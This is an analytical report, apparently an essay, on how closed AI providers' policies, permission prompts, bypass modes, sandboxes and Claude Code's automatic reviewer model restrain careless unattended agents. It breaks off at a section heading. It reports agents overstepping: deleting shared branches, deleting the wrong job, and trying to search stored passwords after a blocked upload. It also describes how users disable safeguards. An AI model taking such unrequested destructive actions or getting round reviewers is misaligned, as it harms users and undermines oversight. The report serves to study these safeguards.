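# Do closed AI providers restrain reckless autonomous use of their models?

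## What restraint by a provider could consist of

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by taking actions, such as reading files, running commands or sending messages, and choosing each one based on the result of the last. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to models that can work this way for hours. They are closed providers, meaning that each keeps the weights of its frontier models (the learned numbers that make up a model) to itself and provides access through its own servers. All three offer settings that let an agent act without asking anyone first. A customer who uses those settings carelessly can lose files, leak passwords or break a service other people rely on. The agent cannot take a step without a reply from the provider's server, but how much careless use the provider could stop depends on what reaches that server and what happens elsewhere.

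### Recklessness, malice and misbehaving models

Reckless autonomous use means letting an agent take consequential actions with neither effective review nor isolation, but without intending harm. An example is a developer who turns off every confirmation and tells an agent to tidy up a laptop overnight, when the disk holds the only copy of a client's files. Review means that a competent person or a reliable automatic check looks at each risky action before it runs. It isn't effective if a person approves forty requests in a row without reading them. Isolation means that the agent can reach only things whose loss wouldn't matter. The same developer could use the same settings inside a throwaway virtual machine without being reckless, so a ban on those settings would also block safe use. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, makes a useful distinction for deciding which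 actions are consequential. Claude Code can restore files that it copied before editing them, but it cannot undo what an agent did to a database or a live deployment.

Safety researchers often classify harms by who intended them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, defines misuse as a user setting out to do harm, and misalignment as the AI system knowingly causing harm that its developer did not intend. A mistake is harm that occurs when there is no adversary and the system does not know that its output will cause damage. The overnight deletion is closest to a mistake, though the definition covers only what the system knew, not what the user neglected. The plan excludes mistakes on the ground that ordinary safety engineering (testing, staged roll-outs, checks on actions before they run) should make severe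 harm from them much less likely. That is reasonable for the catastrophes the plan addresses, but it is less reassuring for harm on a user's laptop, where the user has to do much of the safety engineering and a reckless user skips it.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* puts malicious and careless users into a single category, user misuse, and separates both from misbehaviour by the model and from outside attackers. This makes sense for designing a container, which limits what the agent can do whatever the reason for the trouble. The difference between the two kinds of user matters for enforcement, because a company can look for signs of bad intent in what a customer writes, and a careless customer's requests contain none. A single incident can also fall into more than one category. A model that misreads its task, or follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web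 page (a prompt injection), does far more damage on a machine where the user has removed every check, so the user's recklessness is part of the cause.

### The path of one command

The agent program is the software around a model that carries out the actions the model proposes. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says the model "never runs anything on its own". Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenClaw are agent programs. Many people call such a program a "harness", including Willison in *How coding agents work*. It usually runs on the customer's machine, while the model runs on the provider's server.

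Suppose a user starts an agent in a project folder named `site` and types "free up some disk space". An older folder next to it, `site-old`, holds the only copy of some photographs.

1. The agent program sends the request to the provider's server, together with a list of the tools the model may call and a credential that identifies the customer's account.
2. The server checks the credential and runs the model. The model's reply asks for a list of folders and their sizes. The program produces the list and sends it back in a new request.
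3. The model's next reply names a tool that runs shell commands and gives the command `rm -rf ../site-old`, which deletes the folder and everything in it without asking.
4. The agent program compares the command with its own rules, then runs it, refuses it or puts it to the user.
5. If the program goes ahead, the operating system deletes the folder or blocks the attempt.
6. The program reports the result in its next request. A successful `rm` prints nothing, so the server receives a blank.

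Once the server has sent the command, the provider can affect this folder only through software on a computer it does not own. The provider learns of the deletion afterwards or not at all.

Some products instead run code on the provider's own machines. Codex also has a cloud version, which runs in isolated containers that OpenAI manages, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Code that Claude writes and runs on the claude.ai website runs on Anthropic's infrastructure. In these products, the provider decides what the agent can reach, and a mistaken `rm` can delete at most what someone has copied in. But the agent cannot access the user's own disk, which is often the reason for wanting an agent. A container also does not protect a mailbox or database that the user has connected to it.

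### What each control could do about the folder

Eight kinds of control lie along this path.

| Control | What it has to go on | What it could do about `site-old` | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Nothing; it is a text | Forbid the practice | The provider, though a user can ignore it |
| Account enforcement | The customer's identity and record | Cut off access, before or after the loss | The provider |
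| Usage limit | The amount of use | End a long run, perhaps before the deletion | The provider, though a customer can often buy more |
| Server-side monitoring | The conversation and the proposed command | Withhold the reply or flag the account | The provider; some business customers can restrict what it stores |
| The model's training | The conversation | Produce a question or refusal in place of the command | The provider, though a user can tell the model not to ask |
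| Permission prompt | The user's reading of the exact command | Hold the command until the user answers | The customer |
| Reviewer model | The exact command and part of the conversation | Block the command | The customer |
| Sandbox | The file path | Make the deletion fail | The customer, unless the provider owns the machine |

Account enforcement means warning, restricting, suspending or banning a customer's account. It gives a written policy most of its force. Like withholding a model from some customers altogether, it applies to people, not to what a model does in a particular folder. A usage limit caps how much a customer may use a model in a given period, but quantity is a poor guide to danger. A command that destroys a folder of photographs can be a few words long, while an agent that spends a night carefully repairing tests may exhaust its allowance.

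Providers can also monitor use on their servers, closer to the time of the event. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of traffic through its API (the interface through which other software calls its models) for up to 30 days to enforce its usage policies. The logs can include prompts, responses and the verdicts of classifiers, which are small models that score text for signs of abuse. Customers can have their content left out if OpenAI approves. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic required business customers to accept 30 days' retention if they wanted to use its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it needed the logs to detect attacks spread over many requests. OpenAI gave a similar reason for a new system that looks for patterns across interactions, but OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for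 frontier models* (2026) also mentions an agent that keeps acting after someone has told it to stop, which could result from carelessness alone.

Such a system could match the text of a command like `rm -rf ../site-old` and get the folder's size from the earlier listing. It would have no information about whether a backup existed or whether the user was about to be asked to approve the command. It might not even be able to identify the program that sent the request. After outsiders reported a flaw in Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, Anthropic said that its server could not distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other client. Developers routinely delete old folders, so a server that withheld every such command would mostly obstruct people who intended the deletion.

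The provider's other way to act before the command leaves the server is to train the model. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes training scenarios that put Claude in ambiguous situations and reward it for pausing instead of assuming. A model trained this way might reply that `site-old` contains photographs and ask whether to keep them. This control applies wherever the model is used and needs no attention from the user. But training only changes how often the model proposes a bad command and doesn't make any command impossible.

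Controls on the customer's machine are more exact. One is the permission prompt, which requires the user to approve an action before the agent program runs it. Approval during the run is the only kind of control catalogued in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) that pauses the agent for a human decision. Claude Code's manual mode requires approval for most commands. Codex by default requires it only when a command would go outside the project folder or use the network, so it would require approval for a command affecting `site-old` but not for one affecting a folder of photographs inside `site`.

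A reviewer model is a second model that approves or blocks an agent's actions in place of the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the Codex reviewer receives a compact record of the conversation and the exact action, and examines only actions that would otherwise have prompted the user for approval. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five agents from OpenAI and Anthropic in May and June 2026. They concluded that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automatic reviewers that offered little transparency or control. Codex users have more say than this suggests if they are willing to edit a configuration file, since OpenAI publishes the reviewer's policy and lets individuals write their own. This helps careful users but also lets careless ones loosen the review.

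The sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system places on which files and networks an agent's commands can reach. OpenAI's *Sandbox* stresses that the limits also cover other programs that the agent starts. They apply regardless of what anyone meant. If the agent can write only inside `site`, the deletion of `site-old` fails, whatever the model concluded about it, but the sandbox does not protect anything inside `site`.

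All of these local controls can be turned off. A bypass mode is a setting that removes permission prompts; Claude Code's is bypassPermissions, Codex's is Full Access, and Google's programs have YOLO and Always Proceed. According to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), in the tested programs that have a most permissive mode, that mode also turns off the sandbox, so one setting removes both review and isolation.

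When the aim is to restrain a careless person, a control counts as enforced only if the customer cannot switch it off. Otherwise it is optional. Anthropic points out that Claude Code, not the model, enforces permission rules, so no instruction in a prompt can widen them. The rules therefore bind the agent, but the user can still widen them in a settings file.

Where a control runs usually indicates which sort it is, but there are exceptions. Claude Code's reviewer can run on Anthropic's server, in the same exchange that produces the command, yet the user decides whether to use the mode that invokes it. Anthropic could probably make that review compulsory, with some disadvantage to people who already run their agents in safe containers. An exception in the other direction is that Anthropic lets a company's administrators disable bypass mode on staff machines. Employees may then have no way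 around the control, but their employer has imposed it, and a freelancer with a personal account has no administrator.

### When the provider's server drops out

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it without the maker's involvement. When a customer runs one on their own hardware, a command follows almost the same path as before. The agent program sends the same kind of request to a different address, perhaps on the same laptop, and gets back the same kind of proposed command. But the maker has no account to suspend, no company server keeps a log, and only the speed of the hardware limits use. Any usage policy exists at most as terms in a licence.

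Training still restrains an open-weight model, but more weakly, because whoever holds the weights can train them further. In the model card for its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI warned that determined attackers could train away the refusals and that it would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. It also told developers that they might have to rebuild the safeguards that come with its hosted models. OpenAI was writing about attackers, but it loses the same control over careless users once the weights are released. Permission prompts, reviewer models and sandboxes can stay the same, because they are part of the agent program and the operating system.

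### Three questions to put to each control

1. Does the control bind a user who wants to avoid it?
2. Is it aimed at carelessness, or at something else?
3. Would it survive if the weights were public?

Whether a control binds an unwilling user is a strict test, and perhaps an unfair one if used alone. Many careless people never open a settings file, and a cautious default restrains them about as well as a limit they can't turn off. The default fails with people who find its prompts annoying enough to look for a way to disable them. A provider can deserve credit for either a cautious default or a limit users can't turn off, without having both.

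The aim of a control matters because a company can restrain carelessness by accident. A cap meant to ration computing capacity will also end an unattended run eventually, but a company that acquires more capacity has good reason to raise the cap, and can do so without considering the risk of deleted folders. The question about public weights separates what a closed provider contributes from what any maker of an agent program could supply. A permission prompt works the same way with a downloaded model, so even an excellent prompt is not evidence that closed access restrains anyone.

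## What the usage policies say about unattended agents

None of the usage policies of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google specifically forbids running an agent unattended or requires customers to sandbox it. All three do require human involvement when a model makes certain decisions about people, such as whether someone gets a loan. Outside those areas, they mostly make the customer responsible for whatever the agent does. OpenAI and Google have separate terms that come closer to requiring supervision, but fewer customers are likely to read them.

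### The texts in force

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who uses Claude, whether through Anthropic's own apps, the API or another company's product. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) dates from 17 December 2024 and has no clause on agents. Developers who use Google's models through its API also accept the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), which do have one. Those terms took effect on 23 March 2026, and ConductAtlas found them unchanged on 21 October.

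Anthropic and OpenAI have both revised their rules since the start of 2025. In 2025, Anthropic added a section on breaking into computers and networks, and guidance on agents. It also limited its human review requirements to outputs that consumers see, which left out dealings between businesses. Its November 2026 policy does not repeat that limit.

OpenAI merged its rules into one set for all its products in October 2025. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) presents the latest revision partly as a clarification of the requirements for high-stakes uses. The wording is broader than in some earlier guidance. In OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025), the rule on sensitive areas such as credit and housing concerned automated decisions. The policy now covers "actions, decisions, transactions, submissions, and other steps". This matters for agents because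 they can do a lot of damage without making a decision about anyone. ConductAtlas also recorded a new section on agents in OpenAI's service terms in autumn 2026.

### Outright bans

The bans that apply to every user are mostly lists of harms. Anthropic's list includes developing weapons, distributing malware, disrupting critical infrastructure, tracking people without their consent, and fraud. OpenAI's and Google's lists overlap heavily with it. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* applies the bans to agents under four headings: surveillance, harmful content, abuse at scale and unauthorised access. Its examples include click farming, fake websites and flooding a server with traffic. None of the examples concerns an agent that someone has failed to supervise, and the guidance does not mention backups or isolation.

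Some of the bans do not depend on intent, so a customer could break them by accident. OpenAI prohibits the "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property", and lists malicious activity as only one example. Google prohibits generating content that facilitates harm or disruption to other people's infrastructure or services. Anthropic's nearest equivalent covers critical infrastructure, such as power grids and telecommunication networks. A careless customer would normally break these rules only once an agent had damaged something that belonged to someone else.

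Anthropic and OpenAI also prohibit getting around their safeguards, but using a bypass mode that they supply probably doesn't count. Anthropic bars users from intentionally bypassing guardrails in its products without its authorisation. Although that wording could cover turning off permission prompts, the clause gives quite different examples: evading the sign-up process and tricking the model into producing harmful output. Anthropic also supplies and documents the setting, so it would be strange for the company to treat using it as a breach. The same goes for OpenAI and Full Access.

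A few rules concern how customers connect to a model. Anthropic prohibits unauthorised services that route requests through consumer subscriptions, and Google restricts the use of its coding program, Antigravity, with third-party products. Neither rule depends on how closely a customer supervises an agent.

### Where a person has to be involved

Anthropic lists eleven high-risk areas, including law, medicine, credit, insurance, housing and employment. In these areas a qualified person must "meaningfully review" the model's recommendation before anyone delivers it as advice or uses it to implement a decision. The reviewer needs the training or experience to evaluate it, the authority to change it, and a licence where the law requires one. The person affected must also be told that AI was involved. Anthropic does not define a meaningful review, but approving hundreds of files without opening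 them presumably doesn't count.

OpenAI prohibits automating high-stakes actions without human review in sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure and national security. It does not specify who should do the review or what they should check. Google asks only for "human supervision", and only of automated decisions that have a material detrimental impact on individual rights. A manager who looks at a sample of decisions once a week is arguably supervising, even though most of the decisions have taken effect by then.

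For some uses, human review may not be enough to satisfy a provider's terms. Google bars developers from using the Gemini API in clinical practice or to provide medical advice. OpenAI told users of ChatGPT agent in 2025 not to automate stock trading, and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) bar relying on Claude's actions to buy or sell securities. Leaving an agent to trade shares overnight on a personal Claude subscription would therefore break Anthropic's terms, even if the agent ran in a secure sandbox.

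Existing regulation probably influenced the choice of areas. Baker Donelson, a US law firm, found that the companies' revised policies aligned closely with a 2025 Illinois law that bars AI from providing therapy unless a licensed professional delivers the service. The companies had no similar legal model for coding agents, because giving an agent access to a database requires no licence.

Anthropic requires detailed precautions for one kind of unattended operation, in which a model controls equipment that could injure someone and no person approves each action. A qualified individual must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. The equipment itself, or a controller that does not depend on the model's output, must enforce limits on things like speed and force. This last requirement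 resembles a sandbox, and Anthropic requires nothing comparable of an agent that can delete a company's records.

### Responsibility for what the agent does

All three companies put responsibility on the customer. Anthropic's Usage Policy requires users to make sure their agents comply with it, including when those agents act through browsers or connected systems. Its Consumer Terms also make individual subscribers responsible for all of Claude's actions, which they use at their own risk and should not rely on without checking. Where the law allows, Anthropic limits its total liability to the greater of $100 and what the customer paid over the previous six months. A customer who pays $20 a month and loses a client's files could recover at most $120. Separate commercial terms govern use with an API key.

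The Consumer Terms also contain a catch-all clause prohibiting conduct that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it, its users or any third party to damages or "detriment of any type". Anthropic could invoke this against a reckless subscriber before anything went wrong. But the clause is so broad that it gives customers almost no idea which precautions Anthropic expects.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, are more informative. A new section covers dots, OpenAI's proactive assistants, and "related agentic features". The user is responsible for what the agent does and shares, and must provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". That includes giving clear instructions, setting appropriate limits, and reviewing actions and communications.

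This clause is the closest any of the companies comes to a general rule against recklessness. Because the duty grows with the stakes, it leaves room for an unattended run in a disposable virtual machine. But OpenAI does not specify when the review has to happen, so a user might satisfy the clause by reading a log the next morning. It is also unclear whether the section applies to Codex, whose own section in the same document deals only with licences on generated code. And a lawyer could read "you are responsible for providing oversight" either as an obligation or as a statement about who bears the loss if nobody provides it. OpenAI's terms for business customers are milder. They make the customer solely responsible for evaluating the model's output, using human review "as appropriate".

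Google makes API developers solely responsible for an agent's actions. This includes deciding what the agent may access and "exercising judgment and supervision" when they use it in production (live systems that people depend on). Google's terms also state, "You will not automatically bypass any requests for human confirmation." The Anthropic and OpenAI policies and terms discussed here contain no rule this direct.

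A developer who wrote a script to answer yes to every confirmation request would clearly break Google's rule. Bypass modes are a harder case, because in them the agent program makes no requests that anyone could bypass. Google includes such modes in its own programs, so it presumably does not think everyone who uses them is breaking the rule. The terms also cover only developers who use the API for professional or business purposes.

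Making customers responsible gives them a reason to take care, especially with their own property. It has less effect on people who underestimate the risk, and they are the most likely to leave an agent unattended with access to something valuable. It also means the provider bears little of the loss when they are wrong.

### Three unattended agents

To see where these rules leave a careless customer, take three cases in which nobody means any harm and nothing has gone wrong yet.

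- A developer at an online shop leaves a coding agent running overnight in a bypass mode, with credentials that let it change the shop's live database.
- An office worker gives an agent full control of their own mailbox, so that it can read, send and delete messages without asking.
- A lender lets an agent approve and refuse loan applications from individuals, and no employee reviews the results.

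| Agent | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with production credentials | Nothing in the Usage Policy; perhaps the catch-all in the consumer terms | Perhaps the duty of oversight, if it covers Codex | Perhaps the API terms on supervision and confirmation |
| Agent in control of a mailbox | Nothing in the Usage Policy; perhaps the catch-all in the consumer terms | Probably the duty of oversight, if the user never checks | Perhaps the API terms, if the agent skips a request for confirmation |
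| Agent deciding loans | The requirement of qualified review, and the disclosure rule if applicants don't know about the AI | The ban on automating high-stakes actions without review | The ban on unsupervised automated decisions, at least for refusals |

#### The overnight coding agent

The developer has permission to change the database, so the bans on unauthorised access do not apply. If the agent deletes a year of orders, the shop has destroyed its own data but hasn't broken Anthropic's Usage Policy. The bans would apply if the agent were using a colleague's saved credentials without the colleague's agreement, which Anthropic specifically prohibits. If the database also held other merchants' records, OpenAI's ban on destroying another's property might apply, but only after the merchants had lost them.

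The answer can depend on the employer's industry. If the same developer worked for an electricity company and the agent could interrupt the supply, they would probably break OpenAI's policy as soon as they left it unattended, because the policy requires human review of high-stakes actions in areas that include critical infrastructure. Anthropic's clause on infrastructure covers destruction, disruption and unauthorised access, so it would probably not apply until the agent interrupted the supply.

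#### The agent in the mailbox

Several rules could affect the mailbox agent, but most of them concern honesty. Anthropic requires consumer-facing agents to disclose that they are AI, though the rule's wording fits a shop's support bot better than a personal assistant answering its owner's colleagues. OpenAI's 2025 guidance prohibits concealing AI's role in an interaction, so an agent that replied to strangers under its owner's name might break it. Google prohibits passing off generated content as purely human work only when the aim is to deceive. The owner could comply with all three rules by adding a line about AI to every message, but these rules would not stop the agent from deleting the entire mailbox.

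OpenAI's requirement that users review an agent's "actions and communications" addresses the actual danger. A user who never looks at what the agent sends or deletes is hardly overseeing it, but reviewing everything would remove much of the reason to have such an agent. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published on 2 December 2026, describes dots as assistants that take on ongoing responsibilities and find ways to help before the user asks. OpenAI made them available to Plus subscribers worldwide and enabled them by default for Enterprise customers. In one of its examples, a dot starts a refund request once the user approves, so OpenAI evidently expects a person to approve some actions. The service terms leave the user to work out which other actions need approval.

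#### The agent that decides loans

The lender breaks all three companies' policies, though Google's is open to argument. Anthropic's requirements cover approving or denying a loan and setting its amount or rate. A person has to review approvals as well as refusals, because Anthropic waives human review only for a few decisions that wholly favour the individual, such as paying an insurance claim, and loans are not among them. The lender could avoid the requirement by having the agent apply a fixed scoring formula without exercising judgement. Under the 2025 rules, it might also have argued that the agent's output went into an internal system and never reached a consumer. The current wording leaves little room for that argument, since it covers recommendations that someone uses to implement a decision.

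OpenAI names credit in its list of sensitive areas. Google names finance, but its condition about a detrimental impact fits loan refusals better than approvals. The lender might also dispute that refusing a loan affects anyone's "rights", although Google's choice of finance as an example suggests it had such cases in mind.

The lender's agent would break Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules even if it ran in a sandbox and a reviewer model checked every step. The coding agent clearly breaks none of the rules, though it has neither safeguard. Whether a customer breaks the rules depends mainly on what the agent is deciding, and much less on how carefully the customer has set it up.

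### Whether to prohibit carelessness itself

Providers have reasonable grounds for writing their policies around harms. A flat ban on unattended agents would also cover developers who run them in a throwaway virtual machine, and providers often can't tell those developers from reckless ones. If providers enforced such a ban only after accidents, they would be punishing bad luck, since many others would have taken the same risk without consequences. Suspending someone who has just lost their own photographs would also achieve little.

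The main objection is that a careless customer usually breaks no specific rule until the damage is done, and sometimes not even then. The provider can still act under general powers, such as the right OpenAI reserves to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect anyone. But customers cannot tell in advance from such a power what counts as careless, and it does not help an employee persuade a manager to make a backup before running an agent overnight.

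Carelessness is hard to observe, but that seems a weaker reason for leaving it out of the policies than it first appears. Anthropic requires human review when its models assess loan applicants, even though it cannot establish whether the loan officer reads the answer with any attention. Such a rule is hard to enforce, but the companies have accepted that problem where they consider the stakes high enough.

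The dependence on context is harder to deal with, but OpenAI's oversight clause shows one way to do it. Courts do something similar in negligence cases when they ask what a reasonable person would have done in the circumstances. A company can also write specific rules, as Anthropic does for physical equipment. Its rules name the precautions and exempt household devices that operate within built-in safety limits and could cause inconvenience at worst. A similar rule for software might require a tested backup or a sandbox before an agent gets unreviewed write access to data that other people depend on, and exempt disposable copies.

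Such a rule probably wouldn't change much by itself. Customers could break it without anyone noticing, and the people it was meant for would be among the least likely to read it. It would be more useful to the provider, giving it a clear basis for warning a customer before an accident.

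## Claude Code: permission prompts, the option to skip them, and automatic review

Anthropic's policies mostly let customers decide how closely to supervise a coding agent, so any restraint on a careless user of Claude Code has to come largely from the program's own settings. Claude Code used to ask its user to approve almost every action. That changed in 2026, and most sessions now start with a reviewer model making those decisions instead. Users can still turn off both kinds of check.

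### The six permission modes

A permission mode determines which actions run without a prompt. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six. The last column of the table shows what would probably happen in each mode when Claude tries to run the earlier command `rm -rf ../site-old`, which deletes the folder of photographs, if the user has written no rules of their own.

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | The deletion of `site-old` |
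|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | Claude Code asks the user |
| acceptEdits | Also file edits and common file commands inside the project folder | Claude Code asks, because the folder is outside the project |
| plan | Reading, plus commands that the reviewer model approves | The reviewer model decides |
| auto | Whatever the reviewer model doesn't block | The reviewer model should block it |
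| dontAsk | Only what the user has approved in advance | Claude Code refuses |
| bypassPermissions | Almost everything | The folder is gone |

The reviewer should block the command because Anthropic's default rules block the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, and the request to "free up some disk space" does not name the folder. Despite its name, the acceptEdits mode also runs `rm` inside the project folder without asking.

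### What bypass mode still stops

Bypass mode leaves a few checks in place. Users and employers can write rules that forbid particular commands or always require a prompt for them, and these apply in every mode. Claude Code also asks before running an `rm` or `rmdir` command if it recognises the target as a "critical path", Anthropic's term for places such as the root of the disk, the user's home directory, and the project folder with the folders that contain it. The folder `site-old` sits beside the project folder, so it isn't a critical path and Claude Code deletes the photographs without asking. The check covers only those two commands, so a script that deletes files another way doesn't trigger it.

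On 23 September 2026, Anthropic gave this prompt a two-minute time limit. If nobody answers in that time, Claude Code refuses the deletion and the agent continues its other work, which is sensible for an unattended run. But a more recent version lets users remove this prompt too, by setting a variable named `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`. An agent in bypass mode can then delete the user's home directory without asking.

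Claude Code puts some obstacles in the way of entering bypass mode. The user has to request it when starting the program or in a personal settings file, and a settings file that comes with someone else's project cannot turn it on. The first time, Claude Code shows a warning and asks the user to accept responsibility for what happens. It saves the answer, so later sessions start without the warning. On Linux and macOS, it also will not run in this mode with administrator rights unless it detects a recognised sandbox.

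That exception suggests Anthropic could go further. Anthropic tells users to run bypass mode only in isolated environments such as containers and virtual machines, but Claude Code doesn't enforce this. Since it can already detect some sandboxes, it could block bypass mode everywhere else. People whose isolated machines it failed to detect would need an override, which others would no doubt find online and use too. Still, skipping the prompts on an ordinary laptop would then take a more deliberate step than accepting a warning once.

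### How automatic review became the default

By default, Claude Code originally required the user's approval for every file change and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced automatic review on 24 March as a preview for the Team plan. On 16 April, Anthropic extended it to Max subscribers using Opus 4.7, and on 10 July to all users, still as an option. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August.

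Enterprise customers, and people who use Claude through the API or a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock, stayed on manual approval longer while their administrators reviewed the change. Anthropic moved them to auto mode in two steps, on 25 and 28 September. Since then, interactive sessions in a terminal or in the VS Code editor have started in auto mode on every plan and provider, unless the user or an administrator has chosen another mode. A few still start in Manual, including those that use older models and those in organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

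A different rule applies to runs with no person present, which developers can start from a script with `claude -p` or from their own software with a toolkit called the Agent SDK. According to Anthropic, these runs now start in Manual mode if the developer hasn't set a mode. Because there is usually nobody to answer a prompt, Claude Code blocks any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged another way to approve it.

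The least supervised runs therefore have the strictest default. But if a developer's script can't do its job under that default, the bypass flag is probably the quickest fix. Anthropic suggests the flag for fully unattended runs and lists a container, a virtual machine or similar isolation as required. As with bypass mode generally, users decide whether to meet that requirement.

Users who had already set their own default keep it, though Claude Code may ask them once whether to switch. The default changed for everyone else without any decision on their part. Vonk (2026), who had chosen auto mode some months earlier, pointed out in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that a default also applies to people who never thought about it.

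On 22 October, Anthropic extended the change beyond programming, announcing that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. The evidence it had published for the change came only from Claude Code.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading permission prompts after seeing many of them. In March 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%.

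A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are inattentive. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic points out that users, by contrast, reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before acting. This suggests that people do push back when they are paying attention, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with, including matters of taste.

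Users talk as if they had stopped reading the permission prompts. *Claude code 新手篇 8.5* (timwei, 2026), a beginner's guide from Taiwan, repeats a joke from online forums that programmers have become "Yes engineers", whose only job is to press yes. It also quotes Anthropic's own best-practice guide, which describes users clicking through without reviewing after about the tenth approval.

One way many users avoid the prompts is by writing an allow-rule, which approves a class of commands in advance. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written at least one for shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter for a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can do most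 of what a shell command can. If both figures are shares of all active users, as Anthropic's wording suggests, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one.

The other way is bypass mode. In the same data, 62% of users had either used it or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in it. Some of those sessions will have run in containers, but the figure doesn't separate them from sessions on ordinary laptops. It also predates the change of default, so it can't show whether automatic review has since reduced the use of bypass mode.

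People also skip permission prompts more often as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of millions of interactions, found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Part of this difference may be selection, since people who reach 750 sessions presumably like working with agents. The figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025. Manual was the default throughout, so users who ran without the prompts had to choose to do so.

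More reassuringly, the same study found that users with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages), while more experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is probably true of many of them, but watching is a poor substitute for approval when a single command can do the damage, because an `rm` can finish before anyone has read it. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, so most of these interruptions look like attempts to steer the work.

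Long unattended runs were still rare at that point. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

### How the reviewer model works

In auto mode, Claude Code applies the user's own rules first, and it lets the agent read files and edit the project without review. Most other actions, such as shell commands and network requests, go to the reviewer model before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, written in March, describes two stages of review. The first is a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same material again with explicit reasoning, which clears most of the false alarms. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's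 proposed actions but not the agent's explanations of those actions, so the agent can't use them to win approval.

Auto mode also suspends very broad allow-rules while it is on. Otherwise, almost half of users would have had a rule that let dangerous commands skip the reviewer.

Anthropic tuned the reviewer mainly to catch overeager behaviour, in which the agent goes beyond what the user would have approved, and honest mistakes about what an action will affect. Neither problem involves an attacker. In one incident from Anthropic's own log, a user asked for a clean-up of old branches (parallel versions of a codebase), and the agent tried to delete some on the shared server. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Both instructions were vague, and the agent guessed the rest. This is how careless supervision causes harm, so auto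 mode fits the problem better than anything in the usage policies.

Anthropic has expanded the default rules since March and now lists dozens of things for the reviewer to block, including production deployments and commands that would discard unsaved changes to code. One rule directly addresses reckless autonomous use. In auto mode, Claude may not launch another agent on its own initiative if that agent would run with neither human approval nor a sandbox, though a user can start one with a single flag.

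When the reviewer blocks something, Claude usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. In one of timwei's sessions, an attempt to upload a draft to GitHub failed, and Claude tried to look through the passwords stored on the computer to find out why. The reviewer blocked this, so Claude gave timwei two commands to run by hand, and the upload worked. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. If Anthropic's server is doing the review and returns no verdict, Claude Code refuses the action.

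Users can also set limits in ordinary language, such as "don't push". The reviewer finds these limits by rereading the conversation at each check, so a limit can be lost during a long unattended run if Claude Code condenses the conversation to save space and drops the message that stated it. Writing the limit as a rule in the settings avoids this problem.

### How well it compares with people

In Anthropic's first tests, in March, the reviewer missed nine (17%) of 52 overeager actions that Claude had attempted in employees' sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees. Because the sample of overeager actions is small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only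 actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any mistakes that nobody noticed. But these mistakes happened in real work, so they are closer to the carelessness at issue here than the commands in the later tests.

At that stage Anthropic said auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise use bypass mode, but arguably a step backwards for people who read every prompt carefully. Anthropic called it "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". To justify the new default in August, Anthropic compared auto mode with an average user, who isn't especially careful.

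#### The study of paid testers

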